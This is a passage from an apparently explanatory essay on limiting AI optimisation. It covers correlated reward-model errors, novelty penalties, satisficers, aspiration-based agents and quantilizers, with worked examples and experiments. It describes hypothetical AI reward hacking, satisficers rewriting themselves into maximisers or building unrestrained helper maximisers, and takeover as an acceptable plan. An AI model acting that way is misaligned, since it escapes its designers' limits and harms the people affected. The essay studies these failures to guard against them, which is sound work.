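Adding models doesn't solve the problem if they share errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest mean score among K responses exceeds that response's true value by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. For 1,000 responses, this limit is about 4.1 with five models and about 3.7 with infinitely many. Without shared errors, it would fall from about 1.7 with five models to zero with infinitely many.

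Penalising disagreement also affects which errors the optimiser finds. It lowers the scores of responses that only one model overrates, so the top-scoring responses are increasingly those that all the models overrate.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that models often share errors, though none of it concerns reward models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. J models whose errors are equally large and have correlation ρ are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models, so these three are equivalent to about 1.2. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time,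 while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

Better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

Pessimism protects against an error only if at least one of the agent's hypotheses doesn't share it. Cohen and Hutter's agent has this protection because it includes a doom model for every event in a very large class. Five reward models trained on similar data, however, may all make the same error, and then the missing information has to come from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest comparing the models against two measures of quality whose errors are independent, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge. A single noisy measure isn't enough,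 because its own errors look just like errors that all the models share.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Some recent methods don't rely on disagreement between reward models. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses a single reward model and measures how unusual each response is. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's predictions are worse on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. This could lower the score of a strange response even if every reward model in an ensemble would have scored it highly.

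They tested the method by choosing the best of 512 answers from a small language model. They trained the second network only on the first of the three benchmarks below.

| Percentage of correct answers | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

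The penalty helped on all three. But on the last two, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer, and on the first, the reward model added less than one percentage point. Much of the gain seems to come from avoiding a bad proxy rather than using it more carefully.

Two papers apply the pessimism elsewhere. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, and reports that policies then did better without a KL penalty than with one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n sampling suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and gives a pessimistic sampling method whose performance doesn't fall as n grows. Yu and colleagues consider that method too conservative in practice, because it also rejects responses that are slightly unusual but better. Their own penalty has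 a similar weakness, since both exploiting the reward model and being unusually good can make a response unfamiliar.

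## Can an AI simply aim for "good enough"?

A pessimistic agent scores its plans more cautiously than an ordinary one, but it still looks for the plan with the highest score. Mild optimisation changes the search so that the agent stops once it finds a good enough plan. The simplest rules for this don't work because they either reward or permit endless extra effort. They may also permit the agent to build a second, less restrained agent to do its work.

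### Painting one car pink

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. An AI that optimises hard might cover the galaxies with pink cars. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* explains that a mild optimiser paints the car and stops, because nothing drives it to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

Mild optimisation is different from low impact, which means changing as little as possible beyond the task. An AI could still optimise hard for low impact. Suppose its designers measure impact by the number of objects it moves, and it finds a way to paint the car that moves 12. That is few enough for any practical purpose, but an agent that minimises the measure will keep searching for a plan that moves 11 or 10. Eventually it may find a plan whose impact the measure understates, such as persuading a passer-by to move everything. A mild optimiser would accept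 12, so it would be less likely to find such a plan.

Mild optimisation isn't enough by itself either, since an easy plan could still have enormous side effects. The approach favoured on LessWrong is therefore to combine it with low impact and a small, clearly achievable goal.

### A bounded goal

In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", for searching through options until one meets a set standard. He thought people decide this way because they often lack the information or computing power to find the best option.

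One way to build this into an AI is to limit how much utility it can get. For example, the agent's utility could be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. But the agent can never be certain that any car is pink, so it maximises the probability that at least one is. It would therefore choose a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success over one with a 0.999 chance.

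Suppose the agent has reached a 0.999 probability of success, and each camera it points at the car halves the remaining chance of failure. Ten cameras cut that chance from one in a thousand to about one in a million. No number of cameras cuts it to zero, so the agent always has a reason to add another. More generally, if every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses a little more energy, the agent will use all the energy it can reach.

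The designers could penalise the agent for each camera. With a penalty of 0.00001 per camera, it would stop after six, because the seventh would add only about 0.000008 to the probability of success. However, this protects only the resources whose use the designers remembered to penalise, which is the problem with incomplete objectives in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### A threshold on expected utility

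Alternatively, designers could let the agent carry out any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes, this rule permits absurd gambles. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a plan with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the plan passes a threshold of 9, although it will almost certainly produce nothing.

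Combining the two ideas avoids this. The pink-car agent keeps its utility of 0 or 1 and may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. It no longer has to add cameras, and it may stop at a plan that takes one tin of paint and an afternoon.

But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes the threshold, however many galaxies it uses. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent should choose. People who satisfice tend to consider ordinary options first, so they usually end up with an ordinary one. An AI might consider its options in a very different order.

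### Satisficers that build maximisers

Armstrong's post argues that a satisficer has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes another. So for the same utility function U:

E[U | a maximiser acts] ≥ E[U | a satisficer acts]

If the satisficer has a complicated plan and can easily rewrite its own code, the simplest way to carry out the plan may be to become a maximiser first. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers.

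His title claims more than the inequality proves. The inequality shows that the change is acceptable to a satisficer, but an agent that will reach its threshold anyway has no reason to prefer it. In some situations, though, becoming a maximiser is the only way to reach the threshold. A commenter called BruceyB imagines a game show that starts with a coin toss. If the contestant loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses them.

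Suppose the contestant is a satisficer with a threshold of 9. If she wins the toss, she will accept the 9 paperclips, so before the toss her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for 10, and her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her threshold.

A satisficer that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself. It would plan from the start to refuse the 9 paperclips, as a maximiser would in this game. It would differ from a maximiser only when several strategies passed the threshold, because it could then choose among them by some other rule.

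Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold doesn't help. According to one reply, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, so no new evidence could lower its estimate.

Another commenter thinks the main danger is that satisficers will build maximisers rather than become them. An agent that needs materials might build a machine that gathers as much as it can, then leave it running after finishing its own task. This could happen even if the agent couldn't change its own code.

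Satisficers do have an advantage over maximisers with unlimited aims. A satisficer might decide not to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and could fail, while people would probably grant a modest request. This advantage weakens as the AI becomes more powerful, since a takeover that nobody could resist would also be an acceptable plan.

LessWrong explains the underlying problem using two properties. A design is reflectively consistent if an agent with that design approves of keeping it, and reflectively stable if the agent also rejects other designs. Satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer that requires at least a 0.95 chance of success will accept its own design if that gives a 0.96 chance, but it will also accept becoming a maximiser with a 0.9999 chance.

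Designers could try to forbid the agent from building maximisers, but they would need to define what counts as one. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state. Inside the agent's own reasoning, a step that takes the highest-ranked option is as easy to write as one that takes any acceptable option. A ban would therefore need some way to measure how strongly the things an agent builds optimise. The ban shouldn't cover every optimiser, because a mild optimiser that builds another mild optimiser may be harmless. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a range of good options, make some progress because they are not indifferent to becoming maximisers.

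### Aiming for a target from both sides

Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a goal with an upper limit as well as a lower one. If an agent gets a utility of 1 only when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, it has no incentive to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot that range.

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who works on collective decision making, has developed agents around a similar idea with a group called SatisfIA. The agents' goals, called aspirations, are constraints on what should happen, and the agents have no utility function to maximise. The group describes its work as exploratory in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* (2024).

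The simplest version appears in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024). The agent tracks some quantity, such as a household's stock of apples, and tries to make the expected total equal a target. More is not assumed to be better. From its model of the world, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve after each possible action. At each step, it then does the following:

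1. It gives each action its own target. This is the current target if the action's range includes it, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average to the current target.
4. It carries out the chosen action, sees what happens, and sets a new target at the same relative position in the range that is now possible.

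For example, suppose an agent starts at home with a target of 2.5 apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always works, but public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market, it can buy 3 or 6 apples.

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Target for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
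| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent picks staying at home and walking as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6. When it reaches the market, its target is 3, so it buys 3 apples. The expected total is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

If the agent picks staying at home and public transport, it takes public transport for certain, because that action's target is 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new target is a quarter of the way along that range, at 3.75. It then buys 3 apples with a probability of 3/4 and 6 with a probability of 1/4. If it doesn't reach the market, its target becomes 0. The expected total is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

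The two routes have the same expected total but different risks. The agent gets no apples one time in six with the first pair of candidates and one time in three with the second. The standard deviation of the total is about 1.1 apples with the first pair and 2.1 with the second.

The Heitzig group proved that the expected total always equals the starting target if the target is achievable and the agent's model predicts the world correctly. The proof works backwards from the last step. The random choice in step 3 is designed to preserve the average. The rescaling in step 4 also preserves it, because an action's range is the average of the ranges that may follow it, plus whatever the agent gains on the way. A point a quarter of the way along the action's range is therefore the average of the points a quarter of the way along the ranges that may follow, plus that gain.

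### Intervals and several quantities at once

An exact target requires more precision than most tasks need, so the group also allows an interval. Suppose the household accepts an expected total between 2 and 3 apples. The nearest interval of the same width that walking can achieve is 3 to 4, while staying at home gets 0. The agent chooses randomly between the two, walking with a probability of 5/7 so that the midpoints, 3.5 and 0, average to 2.5. Its expected total then lies between 5/7 × 3 and 5/7 × 4, or about 2.1 and 2.9.

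Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to goals such as buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With two quantities, each policy's expected totals are a point on a plane, and the points for three reference policies form a triangle. The agent can reach any point inside the triangle by mixing actions. At each step, it shifts and shrinks its target region to keep it achievable.

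They prove that this meets the goal whenever the target region overlaps the triangle, and that suitable reference policies exist for any achievable goal. They could not prove how long it takes to find those policies. In simulations of small random worlds with two actions per step, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. They conjecture that this holds more widely. All these results assume a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

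### What the guarantee leaves open

A guarantee about the expected total does not rule out extreme behaviour. In the apple example, the agent could, with probability 5/12, hand the shopping to a maximiser that would buy 6 apples, and otherwise stay at home. The expected total would still be 2.5. The group's own example is an agent meant to restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. If its target is the average global temperature, it could meet the target by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

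The step-by-step algorithm is designed to avoid such plans, but it doesn't always succeed. When the current target lies outside an action's range, the algorithm gives that action a target at one end of the range. If the agent takes that action, it acts like a maximiser or a minimiser from that point on.

An upper limit also suits some tasks better than others. It makes sense for apples, but if the quantity is the probability that a car is pink, an upper limit of 0.97 requires the agent to leave at least a 3% chance that the car isn't pink. Designers could raise the limit to 1, but the agent would then start out as a satisficer. Dima and colleagues note that such an agent may still move away from maximising later, because its target region shrinks over time.

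Many different actions can usually meet the same target, so much of the hoped-for safety comes from how the agent picks its candidate actions. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people, and avoiding states from which a malfunctioning agent could make the world very unpredictable.

Good rules of this kind are hard to write, even for simple tasks. Suppose an agent has seven days to collect 14 apples, and can pick or eat up to six a day. One plausible rule keeps the target near the middle of what is still possible. Under this rule, the agent picks six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third. Another rule keeps each day's picking as small as possible, so the agent does nothing for four days and then picks two, six and six apples on the last three. Both rules are meant to avoid extreme actions, but both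 make the agent pick the maximum on two days.

Safety criteria are themselves proxies, so an agent that maximised its score on one would bring back Goodhart's curse. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against letting any of these criteria fully determine the action. They prefer a random choice that makes actions with better safety scores more likely.

An AI that aims for "good enough" could still build other optimisers. The SatisfIA group acknowledges that a rule against maximising would also have to forbid causing other agents to maximise, but leaves this outside its project. A target with an upper limit removes one reason to build a maximiser, since a maximiser of the same quantity would overshoot. But it doesn't stop the AI from building a helper that pursues the right number of apples by extreme means.

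### Bounded goals in trained systems

Heitzig's group wants programmers to write the decision rule directly and keep it separate from the world model, so that they can verify the rule's properties. This excludes designs in which a single neural network learns the whole policy, as in current language models.

The group started with learning. In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023) modified Q-learning and a deep-learning version of it so that agents aim for a set level of reward. The group later switched to planning because many of the difficulties came from the learning algorithms rather than from the aspirations. Dima and colleagues still think that learning could supply the reference policies in more complex worlds, and report that preliminary experiments with a single quantity are encouraging. Those experiments concern whether agents can meet their targets, not whether the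 targets make them safer.

Designers can instead give language models tasks with bounded goals. A task may have a set point, like body temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. Or it may have diminishing returns, so that a balance between several quantities is worth more than a large amount of one. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a 2025 post by Roland Pihlakas and co-authors, reports that language models tested on such tasks failed in ways that resembled runaway optimisers. This suggests that giving a model a bounded task is not enough to make it a mild optimiser.

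In December 2025, Pihlakas published a research agenda for training AIs on utility functions with set points and diminishing returns. An AI trained this way would have less reason to pile up a single quantity. But if it maximised such a function under uncertainty, it would still have a reason to keep checking that it was at the set point, just as the pink-car agent has a reason to add another camera.

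## How does a quantilizer limit optimisation?

A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan it will carry out. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among high-scoring actions and favours the ones people commonly take. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her workshop paper, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

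### The algorithm

A quantilizer needs a proxy U, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution, which gives each action a the probability P(a) that an acceptably safe source, such as a person, would take it. The agent then:

1. ranks the actions by U;
2. goes down the list from the top, adding up the base probabilities until they total q;
3. picks one of the actions it has passed at random, each with probability P(a)/q.

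If the last action would take the total past q, the quantilizer counts only enough of that action's probability to reach q. If several actions tie at that point, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose a village committee wants an AI to raise money for a new roof. U is the number of pounds raised, and the base distribution describes how often human fundraisers would choose each method.

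| Action | U | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False insurance claim | 5,000 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Auction | 1,500 | 4% | 8% | 40% | 0 |
| Grant application | 1,000 | 15% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Letters to members | 400 | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Cake sale | 200 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average U | | 480 | 760 | 1,600 | 5,000 |

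When q is 0.1, the false claim takes up 1 of the available 10 percentage points, the auction takes up 4, and the grant application fills the other 5. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the fundraisers. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only among things a fundraiser might do.

### Why hidden costs stay limited

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 still commits fraud one time in ten, which is ten times as often as the fundraisers do. It could not have been worse than that. Step 3 gives every action a probability of P(a)/q, part of that, or nothing, so if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a:

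Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the amount by which U overrates it, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives:

average hidden cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost under the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the agent therefore does at most ten times as much hidden harm, on average, as the people whose actions it samples. With q = 0.01, it does at most a hundred times as much.

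For example, suppose one action in a million causes 1,000 units of hidden harm, the rest cause none, and the harmful action scores highest on U. Drawing an action from the base distribution gives an expected harm of 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the harmful action one time in 10,000, so its expected harm is 0.1. A maximiser takes it every time, so its expected harm is 1,000.

A quantilizer can limit the risk without anyone knowing which action is harmful. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if the picker can't vouch for any particular apple, but someone who optimises hard by a faulty measure may end up choosing only among bad options.

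The proof also makes no assumption about U, so the limit would hold even if U were badly wrong or an enemy had written it. The limit doesn't depend on how well the agent searches either. Greater capability makes a maximiser more likely to find the places where U is wrong, but it can't raise the probability that a quantilizer takes any action a above P(a)/q.

This gives the quantilizer some protection against building maximisers, which satisficers tend to do because handing a task to a maximiser is a good way to pass a threshold. MIRI notes that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would hand the task to a maximiser one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in ten million.

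The guarantee covers a single choice and depends on the base distribution, so it can fail over a long series of choices or if the base distribution is unsafe.

### An adversary with a budget

Many other policies also cap each action's probability at P(a)/q. Taylor proved that none of them has a higher average U than the quantilizer. If a policy leaves some action below its cap while giving probability to an action with lower U, moving probability from the lower action to the higher one raises the average. No such move is possible only when the top actions are all at their caps and every action with lower U has probability zero, which is the definition of a quantilizer.

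A worst-case argument explains why one might choose this cap rather than some other limit. Suppose the committee can't list the hidden costs of fundraising, but is confident that ordinary fundraising does no more than £50 of hidden harm on average. Call this bound k. An adversary looks at the agent's policy and then assigns hidden costs to the actions however it likes, as long as they average k under the base distribution.

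The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has multiplied most. For the maximiser, that action is making a false claim. Fundraisers do this only 1% of the time, so the adversary can assign it a cost of £5,000 while keeping their average cost at £50. The £5,000 cost cancels out the value of the maximiser's £5,000.

Against the quantilizer with q = 0.1, the same £5,000 does £500 of harm on average, because the agent makes a false claim 10% of the time. The adversary could instead put a cost of £1,250 on the auction, but 40% of £1,250 is also £500. So whatever the adversary does:

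average V ≥ average U − k/q

The right-hand side is £1,100 here. If a policy took any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution, the adversary could do more than k/q of harm by putting all the hidden cost on that action. A designer who knows only the average of the hidden costs therefore needs exactly this cap to keep the harm within k/q. The adversary represents the search for high U, which without the cap would tend to find the costs wherever they were.

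It also rules out a common way of mixing imitation with optimisation, as Carey points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). An agent could score each action by U plus a bonus for being typical of humans, but if it takes the action with the highest total, it will always take the same one. Suppose that action is the grant application, which raises £1,000. The agent then chooses it 6.7 times as often as fundraisers do. A quantilizer with q = 0.15 also never multiplies any action's probability by more than 6.7, but it raises £1,400 on average. When actions form a continuum, like the angles of a steering wheel, any single one has a base probability of zero, so the hidden harm from always choosing it has no limit.

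### Drawing n actions and keeping the best

An agent may be able to sample from the base distribution even if it can't list every action in it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes an example in which a language model continues a text where a good person explains how they would do a task. The agent uses best-of-n sampling to keep the continuation with the highest U.

Best-of-n has the same kind of limit, with n in place of 1/q. The agent can choose an action a only if it draws a, and the chance of drawing a at least once in n tries is at most n × P(a). The hidden cost of the chosen action can't exceed the total hidden cost of all n draws, which averages n times the base cost. With the one-in-a-million action from before, the best of 100 draws has an expected cost of about 0.1, the same as for q = 0.01.

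With the same limit on expected hidden cost, best-of-n achieves a slightly lower U on average than a quantilizer. The best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. If U is normally distributed, the best draw averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The agent can approximate a quantilizer more closely by drawing 10,000 actions and choosing at random among the top 100. Its expected hidden cost is still at most 100 times the base cost, because each draw has at most a 1% chance of being selected once the agent has ranked them.

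The number of draws this takes grows quickly as q shrinks. A quantilizer with q at one in a million would need about a million draws for every decision. Training a model to sample directly from the top fraction would take less computation, but according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, how to train one is an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* likewise treats the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

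### How to choose q

A smaller q raises both U and the limit on hidden cost, but at very different rates. The table assumes that U is normally distributed under the base distribution.

| q | Average U, in standard deviations above the base average | Limit on hidden cost, as a multiple of the base cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | 1,000,000 |

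Lowering q from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only 1.6 standard deviations to U but makes the permitted harm a thousand times larger. Very small values of q are therefore hard to justify unless U has a much heavier tail than a normal distribution. Some tasks may require them anyway. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about a billionth to have a good chance of finding it. Its expected harm could then be up to a billion times that of a randomly chosen human plan, so the limit would provide little protection.

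If the designers know k, they can calculate the best q by maximising the guarantee, average U − k/q. There is a simple way to do this. Go down the ranked list and keep including actions as long as the next one has a higher U than the value guaranteed so far. In the fundraising example, this gives:

| Average hidden cost k | Best q | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,200 |
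| 200 | 0.5 | 360 |
| 300 | 1 | 180 |

For example, when k is 50, making false claims and holding auctions in a ratio of one to four guarantees £1,200. The agent therefore leaves out the grant application, which raises only £1,000. When k is 300, imitation is best. Above 480, even imitation might do more harm than good, so the agent should do nothing.

In the first row, a q of 0.01 makes the agent commit fraud every time. The calculation is correct, but the committee can't really believe both inputs. If fundraisers make false claims 1% of the time and the average hidden cost of fundraising is £10, a false claim can do at most £1,000 of hidden harm. Anyone who thinks fraud is worse than that should have given a higher k.

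Designers could try to measure k by drawing some actions from the base distribution, examining each one thoroughly, and averaging how much U overrated them. Adding an allowance for chance gives a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how wrong a model is on average in situations like those it was trained for.

Rare disasters can make k large without appearing in the sample. If the committee looked at 50 past fundraisers, there is a 60% chance that none of them made a false claim, in which case k would seem close to zero. Adding a margin for sampling error corrects this only if the designers can say how bad the worst case could be.

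The same approach can set q for an agent that has a probability distribution over objectives. When the designers reveal an action's true value, they can measure the agent's surprise as −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave that value. Surprise is never negative, so it can serve as a hidden cost. If it averages at most 0.5 nats under the base distribution, it averages at most 1 nat for a quantilizer with q = 0.5 and at most 5 nats for one with q = 0.1. A surprise of 1 nat means the agent gave the true value a probability of 37%, and 5 nats means it gave less than 1%.

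The agent then considers every objective that respects this limit and chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest. As its knowledge of the objective improves, the limit on surprise tightens and the agent can safely optimise harder, as Demski suggested, though never without bound. The agent doesn't become more certain of its objective while it is in use, so it doesn't lose its caution in the way Yudkowsky feared, but it also can't learn from people's objections.

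Bounds of this kind tend to be loose when they come from theory rather than from fresh test data. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the theoretical upper bound on the error rate is about 16%, while the actual rate is about 1.8%. If the committee overestimated k by a similar factor, putting it at 90 when it was really 10, it would calculate the best q as 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the agent would raise £1,300 on average instead of £5,000. Designers who saw how much they were giving up would be tempted to lower q little by little. Having a calculated q would at least make it clearer when they were departing from the evidence.

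### When imitating or maximising is better

The argument so far assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so no action is better than U suggests. Carey drops this assumption. He calls the difference V − U the implicit reward, and assumes only that it averages at least −k under the base distribution, because a teacher may leave something out of the objective but should then demonstrate it. Which policy has the best guarantee depends on how positive or negative the implicit reward can be.

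| What the designers know about V − U | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is never above some limit | Quantilizing |
| It is never below some limit | Maximising or imitating, whichever guarantees more |
| It has no limit in either direction | Imitating |

In the first case, hidden benefits weaken the quantilizer's guarantee even though they are good in themselves. If actions can be worth up to c more than they seem, the guarantee becomes:

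average V ≥ average U − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

If k is 50, q is 0.05 and c is 10, the last term is 190, so the guarantee drops from £1,200 to £1,010. It drops because hidden benefits from common actions can offset hidden harm from rare ones, which leaves more harm hidden in the average than before.

In the second case, there is a limit to how much less a method of fundraising can be worth than it seems. If the limit is £1,000, the maximiser is sure of at least £4,000, while imitation guarantees only £430. If the limit is £6,000, the maximiser could end up £1,000 worse off than if it had done nothing, and imitation is better. Carey's theorem, as printed, is that no policy can guarantee more than either the maximiser or imitation does. His proof supports only the weaker claim that no policy can guarantee more than the better of the two, but that is enough for his conclusion.

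In the third case, the quantilizer has no guarantee. Suppose humans take two actions equally often and q is 0.5, so the quantilizer always takes the one with the higher U. If that action does £1 million of hidden harm and the other does £1 million of hidden good, the average hidden effect is zero. Humans break even on average, but the quantilizer loses £1 million every time. Multiplying both effects by a thousand leaves the average at zero but makes the quantilizer's loss a thousand times larger.

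The third case seems the most realistic for an AI that acts freely in the world, with consequences nobody can trace. The first case fits narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and an action that looks mediocre is unlikely to be much better than it looks. U also has to vary enough among common actions for a quantilizer to be worth using instead of imitation. It is uncertain how many important tasks meet these conditions.

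### Why not discard the very top actions too?

Under Taylor's assumptions, an agent does worse if it skips the highest-scoring actions as the most suspicious and chooses from, say, those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The designers know only the average hidden cost, so they have no reason to think the top actions hide more of it than those just below. An agent that skips some actions must give their probability to others, and the adversary can then place the cost on those.

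In the fundraising example with q = 0.05, suppose the agent skips the false claim and fills its 5% with the auction and part of the grant application. Average U falls from £2,200 to £1,400 while the possible hidden harm stays at £1,000, so the guarantee drops from £1,200 to £400. Skipping the false claim is still obviously right, because we know that fraud is wrong. That is information about V, and the designers should put it into U rather than hope that fraud always ranks highest.

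The very top actions are also already rare. The top one in a million makes up only one ten-thousandth of the top 1%.

The answer changes if the designers know something about where the errors are. When the true value is standard normal and the error has the heavy tail used earlier (Student's t with two degrees of freedom), a quantilizer with q = 0.13 draws from the actions that score above 2, and their average V is 0.77. If it discards everything above 5, the average rises to 0.84, because the highest scores are mostly error. With a standard normal error, the highest-scoring actions have the highest average V, so discarding everything above 3 lowers the average from 1.32 to 1.20.

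The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, simulates similar cases. In one, each action's error is normally distributed, with its own standard deviation drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The best actions then have moderate scores, and those with very high scores are worth hardly more than average. This happens whether true values follow a standard normal distribution or are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

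Discarding the top-scoring actions doesn't always work, because lower scores can be misleading too. In another of the team's simulations, true values are again spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, but the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. An action that scores 0.4 is usually worth about 0.4, one that scores 0.6 is usually worth about −0.4, and one that scores 1.4 is usually worth about 0.4.

The agent that sets its optimisation pressure from a limit on surprise often behaves exactly like a quantilizer, but its best policy automatically leaves out the top actions when its estimates for them are too noisy. It can do this because it has a separate estimate of the uncertainty about each action, while Taylor's quantilizer uses only the average error.

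### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games and simulations in which he knew both U and V.

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. V falls by 1 for every time step it takes, and U rewards being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. V rewards distance and time on its foot, and U rewards leaning forward at the ankle.
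- In Video Pinball, U is the game's own score. V subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, where it can score indefinitely.

People had already played Mountain Car 901 times, Hopper about 3,800 times and Video Pinball 380 times. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked these attempts by U, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He used values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01 and trained each quantilizer five times with different random seeds. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise U.

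The maximisers exploited U in all three games, getting high U but low V. The car stayed on the right-hand slope without reaching the flag, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got higher V than the maximisers in every game.

Imitation was a harder baseline to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q didn't improve on imitation by much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so ignoring U altogether would have been better in two of the three games.

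These results don't match the theory very well. Of the three games, the guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, since trapping the ball can only lower V, but the clear success came in Hopper, where V − U has no limit in either direction. People who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to do better, so the attempts that ranked highest on U were good ones to copy. The gain therefore came from a proxy that worked within the range of human play, rather than from the protection against hidden costs.

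The guarantee also describes an ideal quantilizer, while Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited number of examples. With q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Four games are very little data for training a network that plays from the screen, which may partly explain why U showed no clear trend with q in Video Pinball. The experiments support quantilizing rather than maximising a bad proxy, but they give little evidence that quantilizing is worth the extra effort compared with imitation.

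The AI Safety Camp team's simulations concern the errors in U, and the team was still working on tests of mild optimisation when it wrote its report. Two experiments from 2026 used trained models to test methods closely related to the quantilizer.

*Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increasingly chose movements whose predicted scores were too high. The experiment then kept n at 75 and softened the selection, so that the robot chose randomly among the candidates but was more likely to pick those with higher scores. Without any selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time and broke a safety rule 10.3% of the time. The better settings raised safe completion by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection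 lost most of that gain.

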